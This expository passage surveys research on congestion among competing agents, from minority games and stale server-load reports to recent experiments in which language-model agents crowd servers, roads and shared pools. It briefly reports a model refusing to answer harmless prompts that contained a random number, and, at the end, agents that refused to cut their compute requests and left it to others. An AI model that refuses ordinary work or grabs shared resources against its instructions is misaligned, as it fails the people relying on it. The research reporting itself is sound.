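If each agent ignores the report and tosses a coin, A gets 50 jobs on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and one of the servers overloads in about 3.5% of rounds. Agents can do better still by using the report but switching with only a small probability. If A has 60 jobs and B has 40, and each agent on A switches with probability 1/6, ten move on average, which balances the loads and lowers the standard deviation to 2.9.

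But the cautious rule depends on fresh reports. If they arrive one round late, agents keep correcting an imbalance that they have already corrected. On average, A's load then goes

60, 60, 50, 40, 40, 50, 60, 60, ...

and repeats every six rounds. If the reports are two rounds late, the swings grow. Moving only half as many agents each time makes the six-round cycle die out.

### Computational ecosystems

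In 1988 and 1989, Bernardo Huberman, Tad Hogg and Jeffrey Kephart studied this problem in networks of programs that compete for processors and other resources without a central controller. They called these networks computational ecosystems. In their basic model with two resources, let f be the share of agents using server A. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, α times per second on average, and picks the server that looks better. The share then changes at the rate

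α × (p − f)

where p is the share of agents that would now prefer A. The agents judge this from loads that are τ seconds old, and they make some mistakes in comparing the two servers.

What happens depends on how sharply agents react. Near the point of balance, suppose that each extra agent on A makes k more agents prefer B. If k is below 1, demand always settles. If k is above 1, a standard stability calculation shows that demand settles only when

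α × τ < arccos(−1/k) / √(k² − 1)

For k = 2 the limit is 1.21, and for k = 5 it is 0.36. Agents that react this sharply and reconsider once a second therefore need reports less than 0.36 seconds old. With longer delays, demand keeps oscillating, and for some payoffs the oscillation becomes chaotic, meaning that it never repeats and tiny initial differences grow large.

Mistakes blur the comparison between servers, which lowers k and steadies demand, but they also send some agents to the wrong server. If A is fast enough that the two servers would perform equally well with 80% of agents on A, agents at that point would see no real difference, and their mistakes would split the agents evenly. Demand for A therefore settles between 50% and 80%, which leaves A with spare capacity.

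### Agents that predict the system, and agents that predict each other

The trouble comes from acting on old information, so an obvious remedy is to predict the present from the past. In 1990, Kephart, Hogg and Huberman added two kinds of predicting agent to the model. "Technical analysts" extrapolate the system's recent behaviour, as some traders do with share prices. "System analysts" use a model of the other agents to work out how those agents must have responded since the last report. Both kinds can improve performance if they estimate the current state well enough, but they fail in different ways.

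Technical analysts respond to what the system actually does, but they leave out the effect of their own behaviour. The two-server example shows how much this can matter. In the six-round cycle, a single agent that extended the trend from the last two reports would always know which server was currently busier, whenever the loads differed. The latest report alone would tell it only half the time. If all 100 agents extrapolate in this way, however, each correction creates a trend that they then extend. Starting from three rounds with 60 jobs, A's average load goes

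60, 60, 60, 50, 40, 50, 70, 60, 20, 20, 90

The cycle is stable when the agents take the late reports at face value, but when they extrapolate from those reports, it grows until nearly all of them switch at once.

System analysts avoid this problem because their model includes how everyone responds. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman found that system analysts did extremely well with very accurate information about the other agents, but could do very badly when that information was even slightly wrong. For example, suppose the servers are about to have 50 jobs each, but everyone's model miscounts one agent and predicts 51 on A and 49 on B. If every agent then picks the server with the lower forecast, all 100 jobs go to B.

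The hybrid agents did better. They modelled the others as system analysts do, but adjusted the model in response to what the system did, so they weren't stuck with a wrong model as Goodman and Lucas's planners were. Doing both would take more of an agent's computation budget than a technical analyst uses for prediction.

In *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment*, Hübler and Pines simulated just two agents that tried to predict and control both their surroundings and each other. The result was either chaos or a pattern in which one agent led and the other followed, similar to what happens at the bridge when only one robot adapts to its rival.

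### The minority game

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) simplifies Arthur's bar problem to the minority game, which makes it easier to vary how much the agents can compute. In each round, an odd number of agents, N, each choose one of two groups. Those in the smaller group win a point, like agents that picked the less busy server.

Agents know only which group won each of the last m rounds. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for every possible record of those rounds. With m = 3, the table has 8 rows, and there are 2^8 = 256 possible tables. Each agent gets a few tables at random, tracks how well each table would have done, and uses the best one.

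Because both groups average about half the agents, the waste depends on how much their sizes vary. Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, measured this as the variance of one group's size divided by the number of agents, N. If agents chose by coin toss, the result would be 0.25. For agents with two strategies each, they found that the result depends almost entirely on the ratio 2^m/N, where 2^m is the number of rows in a strategy's table. With 101 agents, the game behaves as follows.

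| Memory m | 2^m/N | Swings in demand | Individual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | Much larger than with coin tosses | Nobody wins more than half the time |
| 6 | 0.63 | Smallest | Some agents win more than half the time |
| 12 | 41 | Close to coin tosses | Some agents can still do better than chance |

The large swings at short memory come from herding. Suppose a particular record appears for the first time. The agents split roughly evenly, and group 1 happens to be smaller. Every strategy that chose group 1 gains a point. The next time the same record appears, an agent chooses group 0 only if both its strategies do, which is true for about a quarter of agents. The other three-quarters crowd into group 1 and lose. The strategies that chose group 0 now gain a point, the scores even out, and the process starts again. With 1,001 agents, the crowd is about 250 larger than half the population.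 If the agents chose by coin toss, the size of each group would typically differ from half by about 16.

When there are more possible records, a random sample of agents no longer covers the strategies evenly, and this pattern breaks down. Agents still influence which strategy works best for each other, and near the critical ratio this spreads them out better than chance would. Savit and colleagues put the best ratio near 0.5. Later calculations for very large populations put the boundary of the herding region at about 0.34 when each agent has two strategies. With 101 agents, the ratio jumps from 0.32 at m = 5 to 0.63 at m = 6, so both estimates fall between these two memory lengths. With much longer memories, each table has too many rows for the agents' choices to stay coordinated, and demand approaches what coin tossing would produce.

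### Who gains from a longer memory?

In the herding region, the agents use up all the predictive information in their own memories. When Savit and colleagues ran the game with m = 4, the last four winners didn't help predict the next one, but the last five did. An agent that remembered one more round could therefore find a pattern that the others couldn't.

Challet and Zhang tested this advantage with 1,001 agents whose memories ranged from 1 to 10 rounds. As a group, agents with longer memories won more often, partly by taking wins from the others, but the gain levelled off at about six rounds. Each extra round of memory doubles the size of a strategy, so a ten-round strategy needs 1,024 entries where a six-round strategy needs 64. The model doesn't penalise agents for using larger strategies. If it did, a memory of about six rounds would probably be best in that population.

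When everyone has the same memory length, increasing it can help the whole group. With 1,001 agents, demand swung less as memory rose from six to eight to ten rounds (ratios of 0.06, 0.26 and 1.02). But once memory is long enough to push the ratio past its best value, the extra computation makes coordination worse.

Individual incentives don't lead agents to that point. Challet and Zhang started a population with two rounds of memory and repeatedly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best, sometimes adding or removing one round of memory. Average memory rose in what they called an arms race, then levelled off at a length that depended on population size and how often players were replaced. In a game with five rounds of memory, agents generally won less often as their number of strategies rose from two to nine, because they switched more and chased strategies that had just stopped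 working.

*Collective Motion of Predictive Swarms* (Rupprecht and Vural, 2016) simulates agents searching for a resource that spreads through space. Agents that predicted the resource and each other did better than agents that didn't, but only while the predictors were a small minority.

### Old news about busy servers

Agents in the minority game learn only which side won. Real systems often report the load on each server, but the reports may be old by the time a job arrives. Mitzenmacher, in *How Useful is Old Information?*, simulated 100 servers running at 90% of capacity. If each job goes to a random server, it finishes an average of 10 units of time after it arrives, where one unit is the average processing time.

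Sending every job to the server with the shortest reported queue works very well when the reports are current. But in this busy system, it does worse than random choice when they are even slightly out of date, because all the jobs that arrive before the next update go to the same few servers. A better rule is to pick two servers at random and use the one with the shorter reported queue. Under this rule, jobs take 3.2 units of time when reports are exactly one unit old and 6.7 when they are ten units old. Over a wide range of delays, comparing two servers also works better than comparing three. The rule takes little computation, and it spreads jobs out because different jobs compare different pairs.

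Mitzenmacher then let some jobs cheat by looking at every server and joining the shortest reported queue. The table gives average times.

| Age of reports | Nobody cheats | 1% cheat: cheaters / others | 25% cheat: cheaters / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.23 | 2.20 / 3.22 | 3.03 / 3.26 |
| 5 | 4.94 | 4.67 / 4.96 | 7.16 / 5.71 |
| 10 | 6.74 | 6.89 / 6.81 | 10.94 / 8.24 |

With fresh reports, cheating shortens the cheater's wait, and a few cheaters slightly shorten everyone else's too. With older reports, cheating helps the cheater only while it is rare. When reports are five units old, cheaters and others do equally well if about 5% cheat, so agents that cared only about their average wait might settle near that share. Everyone would then wait slightly longer than if nobody cheated. When reports are ten units old and 25% cheat, the cheaters wait longer than if they had chosen at random.

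Giving jobs load reports of different ages, while keeping the average age the same, also reduced herding sharply and made every rule that used the reports perform much better. Two jobs that arrive together may then get reports that show different servers as the least busy. Some jobs also get very recent reports, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

### More routes, longer journeys

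Accurate information can do harm even when everyone has had time to adjust. In 1968, Dietrich Braess showed that building a road can lengthen every driver's journey. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, proved that telling some drivers about an existing road can lengthen those drivers' journeys.

In one of their examples, restated here with minutes and vehicles, two roads lead into a town square, two lead out, and a bypass avoids the square. One group of 3,250 drivers knows the south road, Market Street and the bypass, and another 1,000 drivers know the north road, Canal Street and the bypass. The first group then learns about the north road. In the table, x is the number of vehicles in thousands.

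| Road | Minutes | Vehicles before | Vehicles after |
|---|---|---|---|
| North road, into the square | 5x | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| South road, into the square | 7.5 + 10x | 750 | 0 |
| Market Street, out of the square | 13.3x | 750 | 1,500 |
| Canal Street, out of the square | 20 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bypass | 10x | 2,500 | 2,750 |

Before the change, every journey takes 25 minutes. A single driver who learned about the north road could combine it with Market Street and arrive in 15. When the whole group learns about it, the extra traffic on the north road pushes the other group onto the bypass, and every journey takes 27.5 minutes. No single driver would then gain by ignoring the north road.

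Acemoglu and colleagues also showed that the paradox can't occur if the network is a chain of sections and, within each section, every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. In any other network, some set of travel times will produce it. Few real road networks meet the condition, so they concluded that the paradox is hard to rule out, though the theorem doesn't show how often real travel times produce it. Parallel servers do meet the condition, so agents in the two-server example can't lose in this way by learning that another server exists. Their problem is that late reports keep them from settling into equilibrium.

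### When better prediction helps everyone

Prediction is safest when the thing being predicted doesn't react to it. For example, an agent can forecast the length of its own job more accurately without making the job longer. But even a correct forecast can cause crowding if everyone responds to it in the same way, as when a flood warning for the ring road sends every delivery robot to the bridge.

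When agents affect what they are predicting, the forecast has to include their reactions. Mitzenmacher tried a rule that estimates how many jobs have joined each server since the last report, then picks at random among the servers with the lowest expected load. In another version, every job adds itself to a shared list of loads as soon as it picks a server. With 100 servers and old reports, both versions did better than picking the less loaded of two random servers, and the shared list did best. The shared list replaces predictions about other agents with a record of their decisions, but every agent must be able to read and update it.

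How fresh reports must be also depends on how quickly agents react. In the model of computational ecosystems, stability depends on α × τ, so agents that reconsider half as often can tolerate reports twice as old. A group that can't speed up its reports can steady demand by reacting more slowly. But a single agent may still gain by reacting quickly while the others wait, unless something such as a higher price for busy servers removes the advantage.

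The agents' errors must not all be in the same direction. When Challet and Zhang copied the best player exactly, the population filled with near-identical agents and waste became enormous. When copies could differ slightly, the swings in demand shrank. Hogg and Huberman had already reported, in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), that rewarding effective strategies could turn a nearly uniform population into a diverse one and bring chaotic demand to a stable point. Copying successful strategies can therefore help or harm, depending on whether it preserves variety. This is a practical concern for agents built on the same language model.

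Finally, a prediction can help everyone if it tells each agent what to do. Suppose the El Farol bar publishes a random list of 60 names every week. Everyone on the list wants to go, because only 59 others will be there. Anyone else who went would be the sixty-first, so they stay at home. The prediction comes true because people act on it, and each person gets an uncrowded evening in 60% of weeks. Announcing only that 60 people will come wouldn't work, because nobody would know whether to be one of them.

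## Do today's AI agents crowd shared resources?

A published list of names spreads people out because it gives different people different information. AI agents that run on the same language model often get the same instructions and news. In recent experiments, such agents have crowded some resources and left others idle. This happens partly because of how they predict one another, and partly because similar agents respond alike to the same input, whether or not they think about other agents.

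### Seven small models and one resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve C of them per round, with C between 1 and 6. Each agent either requested access or held back. If at most C agents requested access, they gained a point and the others lost one. If more than C did, the agents that held back gained the point instead.

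The agents use GPT-2 and other language models that are tiny by today's standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model takes a list of recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4", and predicts the next number. Separate code adds up the model's probabilities for every number up to C. A "follower" requests access with this probability, and an "anti-follower" tends to do the opposite. The agents forecast total demand but don't reason about each other's reasoning, and the models' input doesn't include C or the number of agents.

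Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Every agent requests access at random with probability C/7.
2. Identical models learn by trial and error how closely to follow their forecasts.
3. Different models all follow their forecasts.
4. Different models learn how closely to follow them.
5. The agents also sense each other's tendencies and form groups.

Johnson calculated the results for the first two levels and simulated the others for 500 rounds with each of 20 random seeds. When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads. When it could serve more, levels 4 and 5 did best and rarely overloaded it. Johnson concluded that whether sophistication helps or harms depends on the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents.

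But level 1 had an advantage, because its request probability contains the very ratio that the other agents never see. With C = 2, each agent requests access with probability 2/7, and the chance of at most two requests is

(5/7)^7 + 7 × (2/7) × (5/7)^6 + 21 × (2/7)^2 × (5/7)^5 = 0.68

so the resource overloads in 32% of rounds. The table compares level 1 with seven agents that know nothing about capacity and each toss a fair coin.

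| Capacity | Overload, requests with probability C/7 | Overload, fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Fair coins produce the same crossover, near half the population, without any language model. Agents at levels 4 and 5 probably behave much like coins, because they start with tendencies spread evenly from following the forecast to opposing it. If all seven forecasts agreed, the average agent would request access half the time at any capacity. At C = 1, level 5 agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for fair coins. When capacity was plentiful, their average demand stayed at three or four, so they avoided overloads partly by leaving capacity unused. The crossover is therefore better evidence for telling agents the capacity than for keeping them simple.

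Comparing levels 4 and 5 is fairer because neither gets the ratio. In a version with 15 agents, letting agents form groups reduced overloads by about 12 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population, and increased them by about 9 points when capacity was 67%.

Johnson also reported that some individuals benefit while the system fails. At C = 1, followers at level 5 won 84.2% of the time. But holding back counts as a win whenever the resource overloads, so an agent that never requested the resource would have won 91.5% of those rounds.

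Johnson cites an earlier study of the same game to show that the problem isn't limited to small models. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested groups of three or four agents that knew both the capacity and the number of agents. With four agents and a capacity of two, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and agents deciding by coin toss would do so in 31.25%.

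Coin tosses are a demanding standard for agents whose instructions are to maximise their own scores. A request wins if at most one of the other three agents makes one, and holding back wins only if all three do. In the equilibrium where all four randomise alike, the request probability p therefore satisfies

1 − 3p^2 + p^3 = 0

which gives p = 0.65 and an overload in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as this equilibrium, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

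Model size may not explain that difference. Mori and Johnson also varied the personality described in the prompt and the way they added randomness, and they warned that these could have affected the comparison. With three agents and a capacity of one, groups of cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds and groups of optimists in 89%. That 64-point gap is much larger than the 19 points between large and small models.

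### Nine jobs and two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) distinguishes between finding a resource and sharing it well. In its simulation, 16 agents each have one job to finish within four rounds. Server A is down for the first two rounds and then handles six jobs per round. Server B handles two per round throughout. The status report is two rounds old, so it still lists A as down in the last two rounds, when A is working.

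The agents first had to discover that A had recovered. Under the basic instructions, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna missed 60.9% of deadlines in one version of the test. Adding a 69-word note that A might be unavailable at first and later recover reduced this to 6.8%. With a note of similar length that only repeated existing rules, the rate was 51.6%.

However, discovery can lead to crowding. In a test with 12 remaining agents, 99% of those running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 tried A, and they completed an average of 6.1 jobs out of eight. Only 58% of the Luna agents tried A, and they completed an average of 7.5.

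Ezaki and colleagues then set up a final round with nine jobs left and showed every agent a record of a successful request to A. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

If all nine agents choose A, they complete six jobs and B goes unused. If seven choose A and two choose B, they complete eight. All nine choosing A isn't an equilibrium, because each agent then has a 6/9 chance of success and would be certain to succeed if it alone switched to B.

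Yet most of the models did this. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and completed about six jobs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, sending about two-thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs.

The nine agents in each group had identical prompts. Copies of a language model with the same prompt and settings give each possible answer the same probability, so their choices can differ only because each answer is drawn at random. If every copy chose A with probability 0.74, the group would complete 7.40 jobs on average, which is the maximum when agents choose independently with the same probability. Four of the models chose A with a probability close to 1, so the random draw hardly ever sent an agent to B.

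The agents couldn't see each other's current choices, so they weren't copying one another. Ezaki and colleagues tested whether shared choice probabilities explained the loss by estimating those probabilities from 11 batches of answers and predicting a twelfth. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, the predicted number of completed jobs was off by only 0.056 on average. Shared probabilities therefore account for the average loss, but this doesn't show what reasoning produced them.

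### Giving each agent a different number

The next test added an unexplained random number to each prompt. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed across the 24 groups in each condition.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
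| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Both arrangements used the same 24 numbers equally often, and the models chose A about equally often in each. Sol, for example, chose A in 160 of 216 decisions when agents in a group saw the same number and in 158 when they saw different ones. The gain came entirely from agents in the same group seeing different numbers.

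A related test shows how Sol did this. Sol never chose B when its random number was below 0.7, and chose it two-thirds of the time when the number was higher. If nine agents get different numbers, about 2.7 of them will have a number above 0.7, so about 1.8 will choose B, which has room for two. If they all get the same number, either everyone chooses A or most of the group moves to B together. When most of the group moved to B, Sol's groups completed only two to four jobs.

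Giving agents different numbers clearly helped only Sol and Gemini. Luna and Haiku mostly ignored the numbers, and Opus refused to answer a third of the time when its prompt contained one. An explicit rule worked for more models. When the prompt told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and everyone else to choose A, Sol and Haiku obeyed exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A partial rule, which left everyone else free to choose, helped Haiku but reduced Luna's average from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of the free agents also chose B. Someone has to assign each agent a server to complete eight jobs every time, because random numbers may send too many or too few agents to B.

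Crowding onto A isn't always wasteful. If only six jobs remain, or if the agents have another round, A can finish everything by itself.

The experiment provides less evidence about predicting others. The agents' only goal was to complete their own jobs. When Ezaki and colleagues told the Luna and Haiku agents that nine agents were competing, Haiku still always chose A, and Luna's average didn't change. Sol and Opus crowded onto A even though they reasoned at medium effort before answering. But the study didn't vary reasoning effort within a model, so it can't show whether more reasoning would have helped.

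### When agents share a coin

Sol's use of numbers was no surprise given an earlier study, *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). In that study, each agent in a group of four decided separately whether to take part in an activity. The group's loss was the squared difference between the fraction of its members who took part and one-third. Each prompt contained an identifier, a long random code with no stated purpose.

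Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read the identifier as a fraction of the largest possible code and to take part if it was below one-third. This worked well when every agent had its own identifier, with an average loss between 0.041 and 0.051, about what independent random choices would give (0.056). When the four agents shared an identifier, each still took part about as often, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed a problem. But 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices, and the loss rose to roughly 0.2.

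Giving agents different identifiers can also fail to spread them out. One common format begins with the time of creation, so identifiers created together have the same leading digits. Those digits currently give a fraction well below one-third, and more than 90% of agents took part. Agents spread out only if their inputs differ in the part that the model uses.

Telling the agents to choose at random and independently helped only partly. Among groups with a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. Giving each agent its own random number was more reliable. In all 768 decisions, Sol, Gemini and Luna took part exactly when the number was below one-third.

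The format of shared information can affect whether agents act alike. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari's *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), 17 agents moved around a circle after reading a description of where the others were. Agents running GPT-5.4 mini gathered together when the description was a short numerical summary, but not when it was a histogram of the same positions. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern when each move was large. These agents had no goal and shared no resource, but on a shared server, changing the format of the load report might be enough to make spread-out agents crowd together.

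### When everyone expects the others to move

Shared inputs can also tell agents what to expect of each other. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari's *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads every day. If n agents take a road, the journey lasts

20 + 80 × n/50

minutes, which is 60 when the agents divide evenly. A daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, and with the tip alone journeys averaged 64 minutes. When the message added that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, the average rose to 95. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road because, according to the reasons they gave, the others would switch.

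This is the same failure that two order-1 agents show in Mu and colleagues' A/B game, but across a whole population. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by being the only one to switch. None of the ten groups got out of this pattern in 100 days.

Warning only some of the agents worked better. In groups of 20 where the rest saw the previous day's travel times, journeys averaged 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. About 70% of agents that saw travel times chose the emptier road, while only 4% of warned agents did. If 30% of the group gets the warning, the expected share on that road is

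0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.50

People spread out well across the roads even when they all received the warning. Six groups of 20 averaged 61.8 minutes, because some people consistently followed the warning and others consistently didn't. When five people shared the roads with 15 AI agents, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, and the agents averaged 80.

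The road study also varied how much the agents reasoned, which few of these experiments do. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 91.5 minutes without reasoning, 70.0 with low effort and 74.7 with medium effort. The newer GPT-6 Luna did badly at medium effort, averaging about 90 minutes even when it received only the tip, apparently because reasoning at that level led it to predict the switch without a warning. Reasoning effort is only a rough measure of how much effort goes into modelling others, since a model can use the extra tokens for anything. Every prompt also included an instruction to consider how others might react, so the study can't show how the agents would behave without it.

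### A pool that can run out

Unlike an overloaded server, which is usable again in the next round, an overfished lake may not recover. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents repeatedly decide how much to take from a pool that regrows, such as a lake's fish or a shared pasture. Only the most powerful models of the time sustained the pool, and the best had a survival rate below 54%. Communication between the agents was key to sustaining it.

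One remedy was to have each agent consider what would happen if everyone acted alike. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the reason was that agents might be failing to predict the long-term consequences of their actions. The added prompt told them that the pool would shrink by the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. That amount is the sustainable limit, which the agents would otherwise have to work out, so any benefit could come from being given the limit rather than from thinking about others.

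Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without communication on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 open-weight model. Every agent had a role label, such as "Leader" or "Follower". They compared agents that just chose an action, agents that predicted what the others would do and best-responded, and agents that used the paper's method. An agent using that method works out from the situation whether the team should meet at a target, divide the targets or take turns, then takes the part that fits its role.

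They also tested pairs of agents that had to take eight targets within ten steps. In one version, a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it, and in another, only if both chose it together. The last column shows how many of GovSim's 12 rounds the pool lasted on average.

| Method | Pairs that divided all the targets | Pairs that met at all the targets | Share of rounds the pool lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
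| Just choose an action | 41% | 97% | 27% |
| Predict the others and best-respond | 73% | 87% | 32% |
| Divide the work by role | 99% | 100% | 85% |

Prediction helped agents separate but made it harder for them to meet. When several targets looked equally good, each agent guessed what the other would do, and the guesses often differed. In a coloured-ball version of the test, agents predicted their partner's choice over 90% of the time when they had to meet, but only about 30% of the time when they had to divide the targets, which is when they needed the prediction more.

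Random choice isn't a good substitute. With eight targets left, two agents that choose with the same probabilities pick different ones at most 7/8 of the time. If they succeed, six targets remain, then four, then two, so the chance of finishing without a single collision is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 27%

Yuan and colleagues suggest that predicting heavy use by others gave each agent in GovSim a reason to take more before the shared pool ran out. More elaborate methods of predicting others gave mixed results. The pool lasted 16% of the rounds under one method and 47% under the other.

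The role-based method had an advantage because only its instructions state that whatever one agent takes is no longer available to the rest. To check how much this mattered, Yuan and colleagues added the same instructions to the prediction method. The pool then lasted 39% of the rounds, still far below the role-based method's 85%. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that best-responding to a prediction can itself cause trouble when all the agents reason alike. The evidence comes mainly from one model, and stronger models may predict better, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites recent experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably produce cooperation.

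### One agent per user or one for everyone

A single agent that acts for everybody doesn't need to predict other agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with teams in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on three tasks, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

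| Task | One agent for all (Opus / Sonnet) | One agent per user (Opus / Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|
| Running researchers' jobs on a shared token budget | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 |
| Merging code fixes before a release | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic calendar | 84 / 74 | 71 / 65 |

In a fourth task, agents placed group orders and bookings in which one user had made a special request. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

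The single agent did better because it received every request, controlled every action and had no other agents to predict. Paliskara and colleagues didn't vary how much the agents modelled each other, so their results can't show how much of the gap came from poor prediction.

Many agents on the token budget did nothing, so much of the trouble wasn't crowding either. The share of Sonnet agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Adding a lead agent, with instructions to rank jobs by value, raised the scores of teams of four and eight above the single agent's. In the code task, teams reached 97% once the lead and all the other agents knew the order of priority and the lead had dropped the last fix from the queue.

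For four of the five models tested in the clinic, teams that could read shared patient notes but not send messages did at least as well as teams that could do both. Clearer instructions made more difference. The Opus teams' success rate rose from 71% to 95% when the prompt told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish booking before ending the call. A single agent without those instructions had a success rate of 84%.

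In the group orders, the problem was old information, as with late load reports. In at least 94% of completed runs, someone had sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47–67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus runs with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the check.

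## What happens when the shared resource is computation itself?

The agents on those servers, roads and lakes could think about their choices without using up the resource they were competing for. When agents draw their computation from one pool, every prediction leaves less for the others. An agent that runs a forecast to check whether a server is busy may add to that server's load.

### The delay an agent doesn't count

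An agent working out the value of a computation subtracts the delay to itself but not the delay to others. Economists call such a side effect an external cost.

Suppose a server can run ten predictions a minute for a large fleet of delivery robots, and each prediction gains the robot that requests it one minute, as in the bridge example. If requests arrive at random and processing times vary at random, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait for an answer, in minutes, as

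1/(10 − q)

where q is the number of requests per minute. Robots keep sending requests as long as a prediction gains them more time than they spend waiting for it. So q rises to 9, where every answer takes a full minute and the predictions gain nobody anything.

The robots' total gain is q × (1 − 1/(10 − q)), which is highest when q is about 6.8. Answers then take 19 seconds (0.32 minutes), and the fleet gains 4.7 minutes for every minute the server runs. At that point, one more request takes its sender 0.32 minutes and delays the other robots by about 0.68 minutes in total. Each robot counts only its own wait, so the robots compute more than is best for the group.

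On real hardware the delays can be severe. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which AI agents decide how to run many AI models on shared processors. One agent found that programs sharing processors ran 4 to 14 times slower when they computed at the same time.

### Fighting over a prize or avoiding a collision

Agents waste even more when they compute only to beat each other. A simple contest illustrates this, though it is not evidence about how real agents behave. Suppose n agents compete for a prize worth V. Each can spend computation on out-predicting its rivals, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If an agent spends x and the others spend S between them, its expected payoff is

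V × x/(x + S) − x

This is highest when one more unit of spending raises the expected prize by exactly one unit:

V × S/(x + S)^2 = 1

If everyone spends the same amount, S is (n − 1)x and x + S is nx. Substituting these gives

x = V(n − 1)/n^2

so total spending is V(n − 1)/n. The table shows the results for a prize of 100.

| Agents | Each spends | Total spending | Each keeps on average | Each would keep if they shared the prize equally |
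|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

The agents could have had equal shares without spending anything, but no agent can bring that about alone. An agent that stops spending while the others continue loses, and if all the others stopped, an agent could win the whole prize by spending almost nothing. A lower price for computation doesn't help either. If the price halved, the agents would use twice as much and still spend 90.

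When one robot predicts that both are heading for the bridge and takes the ring road instead, their combined time to spare rises from 4 minutes to 12, before subtracting the time spent predicting. But the robot that predicts gets only 2 of the 8 extra minutes, so in this case the robots compute too little. A robot will skip a prediction that takes 3 minutes, even though the pair would come out 5 minutes ahead.

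The two cases differ in how one agent's prediction affects the others. In the contest, the prize is fixed, so one agent's gain in expected winnings is the others' loss, and the computation used to predict is wasted. On the bridge, the other robot also benefits. A prediction on a busy server can both help and harm others, since it may keep a robot off a crowded bridge while delaying every request behind it.

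### Five agents on one server

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents share a server with 20 units of computing power per round. The agents provided image, text, video, code and voice services, and each did its job better with more computation. Each agent requested between 2 and 8 units per round. If the requests totalled 20 or less, every agent got what it asked for. Otherwise, the server multiplied each request by (20/total)^2.

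| Requests | Each agent receives | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|
| All request 4 | 4 | 20 |
| One requests 8, the others 4 | 5.6 for the one, 2.8 for the others | 16.7 |
| All request 8 | 2 | 10 |

Under this rule, an agent that wants only computation should request 8 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by predicting them. If all five request 8, each gets half of what it could have had.

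The agents had two goals, doing their own task well and keeping total requests within capacity. Huang and colleagues compared prompts that put the agent's own task first, put capacity first, or ranked neither above the other. They ran each version three times, for five rounds each time, and measured how severely the server cut requests rather than how many rounds were overloaded. The cuts were smaller when the prompt put capacity first or ranked neither goal than when it put the agent's task first, but no version eliminated them. The agents saw reports of the allocations and cuts after every round, yet some refused to ask for less and counted on the others to do so.

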